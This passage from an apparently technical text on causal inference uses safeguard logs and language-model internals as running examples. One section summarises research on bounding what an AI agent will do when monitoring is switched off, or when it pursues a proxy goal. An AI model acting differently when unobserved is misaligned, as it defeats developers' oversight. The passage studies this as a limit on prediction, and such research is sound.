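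Stacking chooses weights that predict held-out logs well, but those weights may not give a correct causal effect. Graph 1 and graph 2 imply the same distribution for the logs, so every choice of weights between them gets the same score, and stacking can't be used to determine which graph's effect is correct.

Stacking can also mislead an analyst who applies it to the two regressions instead of the two graphs. The regression for graph 1 predicts harmful output from strictness and risky traffic, and explains 31% of the variance in harmful output. The regression for graph 2 uses strictness alone and explains 1%. Stacking would give almost all the weight to the first regression. The analyst might conclude from this that graph 1 is probably true, even though risky traffic predicts harmful output under both graphs. The regression for graph 2 leaves out risky traffic only because it is a mediator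 in that graph.

*Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats Yao and colleagues' concession that a weighted combination of models cannot reproduce every true distribution. If there is a hidden common cause and the safeguard's real effect is zero, no weighting of the peaks at −0.31 and 0.10 will produce a peak at zero.

A repair aimed more directly at intervals is *CausalGuard* (2026), which estimates the effect of a yes-or-no treatment. It works as follows:

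1. A language model gives a probability for each possible arrow, and the program samples candidate graphs from these.
2. The program removes arrows that the data do not support and weights the remaining graphs by their fit and the language model's probabilities.
3. For each graph it works out which variables to adjust for and computes a noisy estimate of the treatment effect for each case, called a pseudo-outcome.
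4. It averages the pseudo-outcomes over the graphs.
5. On data that it has set aside, it widens or narrows the intervals until they contain the averaged pseudo-outcome at the desired rate.

The last step gives a guarantee that holds in finite samples without assuming a particular distribution for the data. In tests on five benchmarks, mean coverage exceeded the intended 90%. However, the guarantee applies to the averaged pseudo-outcome, not the true effect. If the candidate graphs imply the wrong adjustments, the intervals will reliably contain the wrong quantity. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee "does not by itself repair causal misspecification".

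By default, *CausalGuard* also assumes that every background variable comes before the treatment. If the provider entered the share of risky requests as a background variable, the program would exclude graph 2 before analyzing the data.

Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference*, come closest to fixing the inference about the effect itself. They place a prior directly on the effect and update it with a loss function instead of a likelihood, so they don't have to model how all the data arose. For an average effect, the loss can be the squared distance between a proposed effect and the same kind of pseudo-outcome that CausalGuard uses. With suitable losses and a calibration step, the intervals have the right coverage in large samples even if the supporting regressions converge slowly.

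But Javurek and colleagues assume that the analyst already knows which variables to adjust for, and graphs 1 and 2 differ on this. The provider could apply the method twice, once adjusting for risky traffic and once not, to get a more trustworthy distribution for each graph. The weights of the two distributions would still have to come from the prior.

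## Bounds and confidence sets instead of an average

The provider's averaged effect of −0.11 depends on giving equal weight to graph 1, in which risky traffic is a confounder, and graph 2, in which it is a mediator. Those weights come from the prior, because the graphs are Markov equivalent. Supporters of a rival approach argue that when the data cannot distinguish between two graphs, the analyst should report what each one implies instead of using a prior to weight them.

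### Listing the possible effects

The best-known method of this kind is IDA, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent". It takes a table of continuous observations and proceeds as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables by an edge. Test whether the two variables are independent, first on their own, then with one other variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. Delete the edge as soon as a test finds independence.
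2. Turn edges into arrows where the independences determine the direction, and leave the others undirected. The result represents one equivalence class of graphs.
3. Under each graph in the class, estimate the effect of X on Y by the parent-adjustment rule.
4. Report the set of estimates.

The first two steps are a standard discovery method called the PC algorithm. The third step rarely requires going through every graph. In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, three edges stay undirected, and only four of the eight ways to direct them give graphs in the class. The variable of interest has no parents in one of the four, the same single parent in two, and a different parent in the last, so three regressions are enough. To find the possible parent sets, a program only has to check whether each proposed set creates a new immorality at X.

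Tests at the 5% level on the safeguard logs keep all three edges but don't orient them, which leaves a class of six graphs. The estimated effect is −0.31 in one graph, 0.10 in two, and zero in the three where harmful output comes before strictness. Once the provider rules out arrows from harmful output, IDA returns −0.31 and 0.10.

If all the values in such a set are positive, the effect is positive too. The smallest absolute value in the set is a lower bound on the effect's size. Maathuis and colleagues used this bound to rank the genes of a bacterium by their importance for vitamin production, so that biologists could test the most promising ones. The bound for the safeguard is 0.10, so, ignoring sampling error, strictness has an effect under both graphs, but that effect could be positive or negative.

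Weighting each value by the number of graphs that support it implies a uniform prior over the graphs, so someone who objects to prior weights should object to the count too. Maathuis and Nandy point out that if six graphs give an effect of 1 and one graph gives −1, we would guess that the effect is positive, and that the set {1, −1} loses this information. That guess treats the seven graphs as equally likely.

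IDA is also less cautious than it looks, because it considers every graph in the class but commits to a single class. The correlation of 0.10 between strictness and harm has a p-value of 0.046. At the 1% level the algorithm would delete that edge, and the remaining pattern would point to the collider X → M ← Y, in which strictness has no effect on harm. With many variables, even the order of the columns can change the result. Maathuis and Nandy describe a dataset of 5,361 genes measured in 63 yeast samples. Under 25 random column orders the PC algorithm found about 5,000 edges each time, but only about 2,000 of them appeared in nearly every run. (A later version, PC-stable, removes this dependence for the edges.)

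### Repeating the discovery step

Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, address the commitment to one class and add confidence intervals, which IDA lacks. They perturb the test results, not the data themselves:

1. For each independence test, take the standardised statistic from the data and add normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, about the size of its sampling error.
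2. Run the PC algorithm on the noisy statistics.
3. Repeat this 50 or 100 times, and discard every run whose arrows form a cycle or point both ways along one edge.
4. For each graph in each remaining class, compute a confidence interval for the effect.
5. Take the union of all these intervals.

For 95% coverage, they allow a 2.5% chance of error in the discovery step and 2.5% in the intervals in step 4, which are therefore 97.5% intervals.

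This works because, among enough noisy copies, there will very probably be one whose noise almost cancels the random errors in the original statistics. In that run the PC algorithm finds the right class, so one of the resulting intervals comes from the right graph. The union includes the intervals from every run, so there is no need to know which run it was.

The union is guaranteed to contain the true effect at least 95% of the time, in the limit of many observations and repetitions. This guarantee holds for a fixed true graph and does not depend on a prior. Chang and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes or cycles, that faithfulness holds, that the outcome comes after the intervention variable, and that the test statistics and effect estimates are approximately normal in large samples. Faithfulness is the problematic assumption for safeguards, because their effects may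 nearly cancel.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated normal data with ten variables, each joined to about seven others. Intervals computed from a single run of the PC algorithm contained the true effect less than 65% of the time at every sample size. The union had nearly the same coverage as an interval computed from the true graph, as long as the threshold for keeping an edge was low enough. In a typical setting the threshold was about 0.04, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test at the 5% level. A low threshold helps keep weak edges, whose loss could hide a confounder. They suggest choosing the threshold at which the fewest runs survive step 3. In these simulations, about 7% of runs survived at that threshold, or three or four out of 50.

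Additional repetitions raise the coverage but also widen the result, since a union can only grow. Chang and colleagues call the method conservative and prove no general limit on the extra width. They show that the union matches the interval from the true graph if every real association is strong enough for the PC algorithm to find the same graph each time. They consider this condition very demanding.

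In an application to 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins, 6 of 100 runs were kept. The graphs from these runs differed, but they yielded 22 similar estimates of one protein's effect on another, and the union ran only from 0.84 to 0.94.

In *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery*, Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that the collection of classes from Chang and colleagues' method contained the true class too rarely when samples were small, based on 600 simulated datasets with ten variables. To fix this, they include every class within a certain distance of the original estimate. They also use a threshold that rises with the number of repetitions instead of falling, which filters out more spurious edges and makes the region much smaller at similar coverage. They note that collections of graphs with high posterior probability depend on the prior and don't guarantee coverage.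 For the safeguard, though, even a region containing only the true class would still include both graphs.

### Why the answer can come in pieces

Chang and colleagues' method, applied to the safeguard, would keep all three edges in nearly every run. Given the provider's knowledge that no arrow leaves harmful output, the union is two separate intervals, −0.43 to −0.20 and −0.01 to 0.21.

Ni describes two other constructions that can have gaps. One, by Wang and colleagues, takes each causal order, regresses every variable on those before it, and tests whether the residuals behave like independent noise. It keeps the orders that pass, computes an effect interval for each, and takes the union. If an order places the outcome before the intervention variable, the method adds zero to the set. If no order passes, the set is empty, which is evidence that the model is wrong. With linear equations and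 normal noise, every order passes, so the safeguard would get the same two intervals as before. The second interval already contains zero, so adding zero would not change the set.

The other construction, by Strieder and Drton, tests each possible value t of the effect directly. The analyst fits a model to one half of the data, computes its likelihood on the other half, and divides this by the highest likelihood that any graph with an effect of exactly t can reach on that second half. A 95% set includes every t for which this ratio is at most 20. At the true value, the ratio has an expected value of at most one, so it exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. This holds in samples of any size, but only if all noise terms have the same variance, which is doubtful for the safeguard. Ni also warns that a program that fails to find the highest likelihood for the denominator will reject too many values.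 The set can consist of zero and a separate range of other values, because a reversed arrow makes the effect exactly zero.

A confidence set can be much shorter if the analyst reports the separate intervals from the candidate graphs instead of one interval that also covers the gap between them. Zhao (2026) proves in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* that, for linear-Gaussian models, the total length of the union of these intervals is at most a fixed multiple of the length needed by an analyst who knew the graph. A single interval must also cover the gap, which does not shrink with more data. For the safeguard, a single interval covering both 95% intervals is three times as long as either of them with 400 deployments, and about 21 times as long with 40,000.

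Zhao also works out when a weak edge causes this problem. Suppose the logs record the default setting in force when each operator signed up, and that this default affects strictness but nothing else directly. The default would be uncorrelated with risky traffic under graph 1 and correlated with it under graph 2, so we could use the logs to tell the graphs apart. If the default barely influences strictness, we can't, and because the two effects are still 0.41 apart, no valid single interval can be short. Zhao calls a weak edge like the one from the default to strictness malignant. A weak edge between strictness and traffic would be benign, because the effects under the two graphs would almost agree.

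### Bounds on what an agent will do elsewhere

All the sets so far assume that the logs record every common cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, drop that assumption but study a different problem. An observer has watched an AI agent in one environment and wants to predict its decision in another, where somebody has fixed a variable at a new value.

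The analysis assumes that the agent acts as if it had a world model, in the form of a structural causal model, and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under it. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their consequences and the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is also assumed to be "grounded", meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment. Different world models can fit these assumptions and observations but still disagree about the new environment.

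The observer can rule out decision B if another decision, A, has the higher expected utility in every compatible world model. Take the simplest case, in which utility is either 0 or 1, the agent sees no further context, and the new environment fixes a variable Z at z. The smallest possible advantage of A over B is then

P(Z = z and utility 1 under A) + P(Z = z and utility 0 under B) − 1

The formula uses observed outcomes from cases where Z already equalled z. For all other cases it assumes the worst case, in which A would have failed and B would have succeeded. Bellot and colleagues show that this bound is exact. If it is negative for every alternative to B, some compatible world model makes B the best choice.

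In their example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments. The new patients all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a value that 40% of the original patients had. Among those 40%, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the largest is 0.8. The evidence favours treatment 1, but the observer cannot rule out either choice.

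The formula implies that the bounds are useless for rare conditions. They are useful only if the two probabilities add up to more than one, which means that Z equalled z in more than half of the original cases, averaged over the two decisions. Suppose developers switched off monitoring in 5% of an agent's training runs and want to know how it will act when monitoring is always off. The range of possible advantages has a width of 1.9, out of a maximum of 2, however well the agent behaved in that 5%.

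Weaker assumptions widen the bounds further. In one calculation, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the agent's world model is only approximately right about the original environment, and to −0.64 if the agent pursues a proxy that agrees with the observed utility at least 90% of the time when that utility is 1. If the proxy has no known link to the observed utility, or if the observer knows that a mechanism will change but not how, the smallest possible advantage is −1 and the agent's behaviour rules out no values. Observing the agent in several environments or knowing where hidden common causes can occur narrows the bounds.

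### Choosing between a set and an average

For the safeguard, the approaches give these results:

| What the provider reports | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | −0.31 and 0.10 | None stated |
| Union of 95% intervals | −0.41 to −0.21 and 0.00 to 0.20 | At least 95% under either graph |
| One interval around both | −0.41 to 0.20 | At least 95% under either graph |
| Average, graph 1 at 50% | −0.40 to 0.18 | 95% on average over the prior |
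| Average, graph 1 at 98% | −0.41 to −0.18 | 95% on average over the prior, but zero under graph 2 |

The last row is the best argument for the union. A provider that is wrongly confident in graph 1 gets an averaged interval that misses the true effect, while the union contains it. The union protects only against errors in the weights. Ruling out arrows from harmful output gives every graph with such an arrow a probability of zero in both approaches, and a hidden common cause can put the true effect outside every interval.

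The union contains the effects that the data and the causal assumptions allow. If they all had the same sign, that would settle the decision. Here their signs differ, so the provider also needs a decision rule, and the union gives no reason to prefer either of the two rules considered here. A provider that wants to avoid the worst outcome would leave the safeguard alone, since tightening it might add 0.10 to harm. One that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would tighten it, since leaving it alone might forgo a reduction of 0.31.

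An average gives the expected effect under those assumptions and a view about which graph is right. It always ranks the options, even when no evidence supports that view. With equal weights, the average of −0.11 favours tightening, but the logs provide only the two effects and no evidence for choosing between them. The average is therefore a poor basis for a published finding. It is a reasonable basis for a decision if the weights reflect real knowledge of how operators choose their settings, and a provider with such knowledge would waste it by reporting only the set.

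The provider can report the two intervals together with the probability of graph 1 at which the decision changes. Tightening has lower expected harm whenever that probability is above 24%. Two engineers who put it at 40% and 90% would disagree about the expected effect, but both would choose to tighten.

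## Where linear effects fail in learned systems

All the estimates for the safeguard so far rest on the assumption that the equations are linear. Linearity implies three separate claims about how an intervention works, and a provider can test each of them.

| Claim | What it means for the safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is the same at every dose | The step from lax to medium changes harm as much as the step from medium to strict | Try at least three settings and compare the steps |
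| Separate interventions add up | A stricter filter and extra refusal training together achieve the sum of what each achieves alone | Try neither, each alone, and both |
| The effect does not depend on other variables | Strictness works as well on risky traffic as on ordinary traffic | Estimate the effect separately where traffic is more and less risky |

The tests in the last two rows look for the same quantity. Suppose that

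Y = aX + bZ + cXZ + noise

Raising X by one unit changes the expected outcome by a + cZ. If Z is a background variable, such as the share of risky requests, the effect of X differs between deployments. If Z is another intervention, switching on both changes the outcome by a + b + c, while the separate effects add up to only a + b. In either case, the provider can estimate the interaction c from four average outcomes, with X and Z each set to 0 or 1:

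c = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

### What an average of linear graphs leaves out

Each linear graph gives X a single effect, so no choice of weights in Bayesian model averaging can produce an effect that varies with Z.

In the safeguard example, suppose that the equation for harmful output contains an extra term, 0.2XM, and that strictness X and risky traffic M are jointly normal. The product XM is then uncorrelated with both X and M, so the three correlations are still 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. A linear-Gaussian score such as BGe uses only means, variances and correlations, so it would produce the same graph posterior, and the regressions would give the same two estimates, −0.31 and +0.10.

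Under graph 1, where M is a confounder, the true effect of strictness is −0.31 + 0.2M. It is −0.31 in a deployment with average traffic, −0.11 where traffic is one standard deviation riskier, and +0.09 where it is two standard deviations riskier. Stricter safeguards would increase harm in the riskiest 6% of deployments, which are probably the ones the provider worries about most.

Under graph 2, strictness changes M, and the interaction turns into a curve:

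E[Y | do(X = x)] = 0.10x + 0.12x² + constant

Raising strictness from one standard deviation below average to the average lowers harm by 0.02. Raising strictness by another standard deviation increases harm by 0.22, and the next increases it by 0.46. An interaction with a mediator thus appears as a dose-dependent effect.

The provider can find this interaction by adding the product XM to the regression of Y on X and M. With 400 logs, the Bayesian information criterion would favour including the product by about 700,000 to one. If the coefficient were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the criterion would favour leaving the product out by about seven to one, and the provider would need about 1,500 logs before it favoured inclusion. Finding the interaction would not help the provider choose between graphs 1 and 2, because both contain the same equation for Y.

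### Multiplication inside a language model

Products like XZ are common inside language models. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, multiplies activations, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, work through a very small case. A unit receives an input x and passes it to two other units, and the output is the product of their values, x². One intervention adds δ₁ to the first unit, which changes both copies. Another adds δ₂ to only one of the copies. The effects on the output are:

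δ₁ alone: 2xδ₁ + δ₁²

δ₂ alone: xδ₂

Both: 2xδ₁ + δ₁² + xδ₂ + δ₁δ₂

If x is 3 and both additions are 1, the separate effects are 7 and 3, but the joint effect is 11 rather than 10. The other two claims also fail, because doubling δ₁ raises its effect from 7 to 16 rather than 14, and the effect of δ₂ depends on x.

A linear approximation can partly account for the interaction if the analyst updates it with a new measurement after each change. Before any intervention, the output rises by about 2x = 6 per unit of δ₁. Once δ₂ is in place, the slope is 2x + δ₂ = 7, which includes the interaction.

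Ernst and colleagues also looked for these failures in Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model. They wanted it to translate English words into French without an instruction or example in the prompt. They used a linear approximation to predict how much changing each neuron (here, a single activation) would raise the score of the correct French word, then tested neurons sampled from the 16 with the highest predictions. Changing some of these neurons lowered the score, and the response to larger changes was curved. When they changed two neurons in different layers at once, the best strength differed between them.

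Their full method updates the approximation repeatedly. On six tasks such as translation, changing 64 neurons chosen this way gave Llama 3.2 an average accuracy of 89%, compared with 66% for 64 chosen by the initial approximation. For the larger Qwen 3 model, the figures were 87% and 53%. Interactions are one reason for the gap, and another is that the simpler method had to use the same scaling factor for all neurons. With several thousand neurons, the accuracies were closer, at 90% and 84% for Llama and 89% and 80% for Qwen.

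### Self-repair

When researchers remove one part of a trained network, other parts sometimes take over its function. This self-repair can make an important part look dispensable. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair in GPT-2-small, an early language model with 124 million parameters.

Gong and colleagues used prompts in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. The model should continue with "Mary". The outcome is a margin, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 2.57 in the intact model. The model has 144 attention heads, units that carry information from one position in the text to another. Earlier research had identified three heads, called name movers, that help to write the correct name, and eight backups. Gong and colleagues removed heads by setting their outputs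 to zero, one at a time and then together.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together lowered the margin by almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each head individually. Removing only one group or the other lowered it by 0.28 and 0.30, so the remaining 0.72, more than half of the total, is an interaction between the two groups. For a random set of heads of the same size, the effects were roughly additive.

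The backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. To test whether this mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. The eight backups are only part of the explanation, because the combined contribution of the other 133 heads also rose, from −0.77 to +0.39, a change about as large as that of the backups.

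Removing a single backup lowered the margin by 0.047 on average when the name movers were at full strength. As Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by a quarter at a time, the average drop rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. The increases are nearly equal, as a product term predicts, since the effect of one variable then changes in proportion to the other.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfect backup can be impossible to detect in the intact model. Their construction amounts to

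Y = X + Z − XZ

where X is 1 if the main component is present and Z is 1 if the backup is. With both present, Y is 1. Removing either one leaves Y at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. In the intact model, the backup has the same activation as a component that does nothing, the same derivative of the output and the same effect when removed alone. An analyst who built a causal graph from single removals would leave out the arrows from both X and Z, and would predict that removing both is harmless. This is a violation of faithfulness even though the data come from experiments.

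Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect with and without the name movers, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. This takes 283 runs over the test prompts, compared with 567 for testing every pair of a name mover and another head. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution method they applied to the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output tracked that of the name movers in the intact model reached 93%, so the backups were not perfectly hidden. Both rankings require the analyst to name the main components in advance.

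It is less clear how common strong self-repair is. The study chose this circuit because its backups were already known. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 test cases, which covered four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. In these models, removing a main group of heads together with ten that their method selected did more damage than removing the main group with ten random heads. That comparison does not test additivity, which would require comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects.

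Testing safeguards one at a time can mislead. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 dangerous requests and has two safeguards, an input filter and refusal training. Each stops 90% of the dangerous requests that reach it, independently of the other.

| Protections in place | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Filter only | 100 |
| Refusal training only | 100 |
| Both | 10 |

If the provider switches off one safeguard at a time and leaves the other on, each seems to prevent only 90 harmful answers. These effects sum to 180, but switching off both safeguards would add 990 harmful answers. If the provider starts with neither safeguard and tests each one alone, each seems to prevent 900, and the sum of 1,800 exceeds the number of requests. Testing safeguards one at a time can therefore undervalue or overvalue the pair, depending on whether the tests start with both on or both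 off.

In this example, refusal training has less left to stop when the filter is on, but neither protection itself changes. If the model also compensated for losing some of its refusal training, as GPT-2-small did for the loss of its name movers, that would be a further interaction.

Changing the scale sometimes makes effects additive again. Here each protection divides the number of harmful answers by ten, so a linear model of the logarithm of that number would be exactly right. That model would fail if both protections missed the same requests, because adding the second to the first would then have no effect on any scale.

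### Interaction terms in activation patching

Setting a component to zero is a crude intervention, and many researchers use activation patching instead. They run a model on two prompts and copy one component's activation from one run into the other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimate includes an interaction as well as the effect that passes through the component alone.

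Take a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted version with different names. There are two ways to patch:

- In noising, researchers run the clean prompt, insert the component's activation from the corrupted run, and measure how much the result worsens.
- In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt, insert the clean activation, and measure how much the result improves.

In a linear model, both would give the same number. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that in general

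noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction is the four-way difference c from the start of this section, where X is the component and Z is everything that bypasses it. The filter also has an interaction of this kind. Removing it from the fully protected system reduces the number of blocked requests by 90, and adding it to the unprotected system increases the number by 900, so the interaction is 90 − 900 = −810.

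They also show that the size of the interaction is at most the product of how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how strongly the rest of the network curves over that range. The interaction is zero if the rest of the network is affine (linear plus a constant) over that range.

This fits the experiments. In a grammar task where the two prompts differ in one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it introduced new ones. In a larger version of GPT-2, the correlation fell to 0.15.

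One name mover had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.58, but a noising effect of only 0.29, which put it in twelfth place. An interaction can even reverse the sign of an effect. Removing the 118 heads outside the known circuit lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone. (For these tests, "removing" a head means replacing its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt.)

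Without the name movers, one backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting the task to helping. But the effects of three of the four backups that most resemble name movers barely changed. Since Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero instead of replacing them, the amount of self-repair may depend on how researchers remove a component.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that the kind of intervention matters even in a perfectly additive network. Suppose a component contributes 3 to the output on one prompt and 1 on another. Patching its value from the first prompt into the second adds 2, while deleting it from the second subtracts 1. The two effects are not interchangeable, because patching measures how much the component's contribution differs between prompts, while deletion measures its whole contribution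 on one prompt. An analyst who writes do(X = x) for a network component therefore has to specify the value x.

Khemais also measured interactions in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Across 39 ways of removing components, the additive model predicted the altered network less accurately when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 suggested that the additive model was reliable below a clear threshold of interaction size, but the other 25 did not confirm this.

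Researchers check methods for finding circuits on small transformers compiled from known algorithms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers, and in 99 of them the interactions were essentially zero. A method that assumes additivity could therefore pass a test on such transformers and still fail on a trained model.

### A linear causal graph of benchmark capabilities

Linear equations may work better for a model's overall behaviour than for its internal components. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear causal graph to the scores of more than 1,500 language models on six benchmarks. The graph has three unobserved capabilities. General problem solving affects instruction following, and both can affect mathematical reasoning.

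Most of these models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. A stronger base model raises many scores at once, so the base model is a confounder. Jin and colleagues therefore analysed the models fine-tuned from each base model separately. They required the same graph and the same relation between capabilities and benchmarks for every base model, but let the strength of the arrows differ.

To find the capabilities and the arrows, they proceeded as follows:

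1. For each base model, split the variation in scores into independent sources. This works only if the sources are not normally distributed, the same condition that lets LiNGAM orient arrows.
2. Look for one conversion from scores to capabilities that suits every base model, such that each source directly affects one capability and reaches others only by way of it.
3. Try every order of the sources, and keep the one that comes closest to meeting these conditions.

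Jin and colleagues started with eight base models. They set three aside because the scores of their descendants varied in a different pattern, and dropped a fourth because the graph fitted better without it. The fit was close for the descendants of the remaining four, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, but partly because of this selection. Jin and colleagues limit their causal conclusions to these four models.

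The method also determines each capability only up to a mixture with those that come before it, and Jin and colleagues chose the mixtures that best matched single benchmarks. With that choice, the arrow from instruction following to mathematics has a weight of about 0.3 in the Llama models and 0.5 to 0.6 in the Qwen models. If we redefine mathematical ability by subtracting 0.3 times instruction following, the model fits exactly as well, but the arrow practically disappears for Llama. In this version, the mathematics benchmark measures some instruction following along with mathematics. We cannot tell from the scores which version is right, much as we cannot choose between graph 1 and graph 2 from the provider's logs.

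The capability labels are also imprecise. The capability labeled "instruction following" has a weight of 0.93 on the instruction benchmark IFEval, but also 0.77 on the mathematics benchmark.

Jin and colleagues tested one arrow in the causal graph by intervention. They fine-tuned models on data for IFEval and checked whether mathematics scores also rose. The last model in the table is not one of the four used to build the graph.

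| Base model | IFEval score, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

The two Qwen models improved in mathematics, as the graph predicts. Llama-3-8B did not, although its fitted arrow implies a gain of roughly nine percentage points. Jin and colleagues read the results as support for the arrow and note that the effect should be larger in Qwen models, but the evidence for the arrow in Llama is weak at best.

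*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) did not intervene on general problem solving, which seems to depend mostly on pretraining compute. It also could not change mathematical ability alone, since training on mathematics often damages other skills. The arrow from general problem solving to instruction following is less stable. According to the paper's project page, the first capability turned into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following when two more base models were added. The link from instruction following to mathematics held up better.

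Three dimensions account for about 97% of the variance in the leaderboard scores, but we can infer little about causes from this, because scores can lie close to a three-dimensional space whichever way the causal arrows point. The number of dimensions also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension approximates results on 39 benchmarks well, as we would expect if the models differ greatly in overall strength. Holding the base model fixed removes much of that difference.

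The same restriction probably helps the linear equations fit. When Jin and colleagues compared models across a wide range of pretraining computation, scores on a general reasoning benchmark followed an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. A straight line can approximate a short stretch of that curve, but not all of it.

### When a linear model is good enough

Linear models are more accurate for small changes, because interactions shrink faster than effects as interventions get smaller. In the example with x² and x = 3, two interventions of size 1 have a joint effect of 11, of which the interaction is 1, or 9%. If both interventions are a tenth as large, the joint effect is 0.92 and the interaction is 0.01, or 1%. A provider that adjusts a continuous threshold slightly can probably rely on a linear estimate. Switching a filter from its laxest to its strictest setting and removing a round of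 training are not small changes.

A linear model can also give the right average effect over many cases. With the extra term 0.2XM, the effect of −0.31 under graph 1 is still correct on average across the provider's present deployments, but not when the mix of traffic changes. If traffic everywhere became riskier by one standard deviation, the average effect would shrink to −0.11.

However, averaging over many prompts does not remove interactions between components. The interaction between the name-mover circuit and the other heads was −2.52 after averaging over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Even an accurate average effect for one intervention can poorly predict what happens when the provider combines it with another.

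Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a main effect. Suppose an experiment divides n deployments equally among the four combinations of two safeguards, and outcomes within each group have variance σ². The estimate of a safeguard's main effect compares two halves of the sample, so its variance is 4σ²/n. The interaction estimate combines four groups of n/4 deployments, so its variance is 16σ²/n and its standard error is twice as large. To measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect, the provider needs four times as many deployments. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, the same relative precision takes 16 times as many.

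The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of safeguards. Ten safeguards have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Flexible methods such as Gaussian process networks and MACE-TNP don't assume that effects are linear, but they require much more computation or many realistic simulated examples.

Adding a few product terms where interactions are likely is more practical. In GPT-2-small, the large interaction was between attention heads that do the same job, while the effects of a random set of heads were roughly additive. If safeguards behave similarly, the provider should start with those meant to stop the same requests and test each one with the others on and with the others off, in a setting where a failure can do no harm.

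## Causal structure that varies between models and shifts under training

Bayesian model averaging assumes that a single unknown causal graph generated all the data, even when interactions complicate the equations. This assumption is doubtful for language models, because two models can have different graphs on the same task, and retraining a model can change its graph.

### One unknown graph or many different ones

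The provider's 400 deployments need not share a graph. Some operators may tighten the safeguard because their traffic is risky, as in graph 1. Elsewhere, a strict safeguard may drive ordinary users away, as in graph 2. A weight of one half on graph 1 can therefore mean two different things:

| | One unknown graph | A mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the weight | Graph 1 holds in all deployments or in none, with equal probability | Graph 1 holds in half of the deployments |
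| Average effect of tightening everywhere | Either −0.31 or +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Effect in one deployment | The same as the average | −0.31 or +0.10, depending on the deployment |
| What an experiment in one deployment reveals | The graph of all 400 | The graph of that deployment |

Bayesian model averaging assumes that all deployments share one unknown graph. If their graphs differ, the mean of −0.11 is still the correct average change in harm when every operator tightens the safeguard by one standard deviation, but no single deployment has that effect. The effect's standard deviation of 0.21 then measures how much the effect varies between deployments, not how uncertain the provider should be about the average. A provider that knew each deployment's graph could tighten the safeguard only where graph 1 holds, which would lower average harm by 0.16 instead of 0.11.

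The provider cannot tell from the logs which situation it is in. Graphs 1 and 2 imply the same distribution, so a mixture of them implies it too.

Pooling different systems can also hide an effect altogether. Suppose one more unit of strictness lowers harm by 0.5 in half of the deployments and raises it by 0.5 in the rest. The correlation in the pooled logs is then zero, so a linear-Gaussian score would favour the graph without an arrow from strictness to harm, by about 20 to one with 400 deployments and 200 to one with 40,000. More data would therefore raise the posterior probability of a graph that is wrong for every deployment.

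Something similar happens in real data. *A Unified Framework for Structure-Aware Clustering and Heterogeneous Causal Graph Learning* (2026) sorted 7,446 cells into six groups, each with a different graph of how proteins affect one another. The graph fitted to all the cells together lacked links clearly present in some groups. *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs* (2020) points out that a single graph usually cannot represent the causal effects in a mixture.

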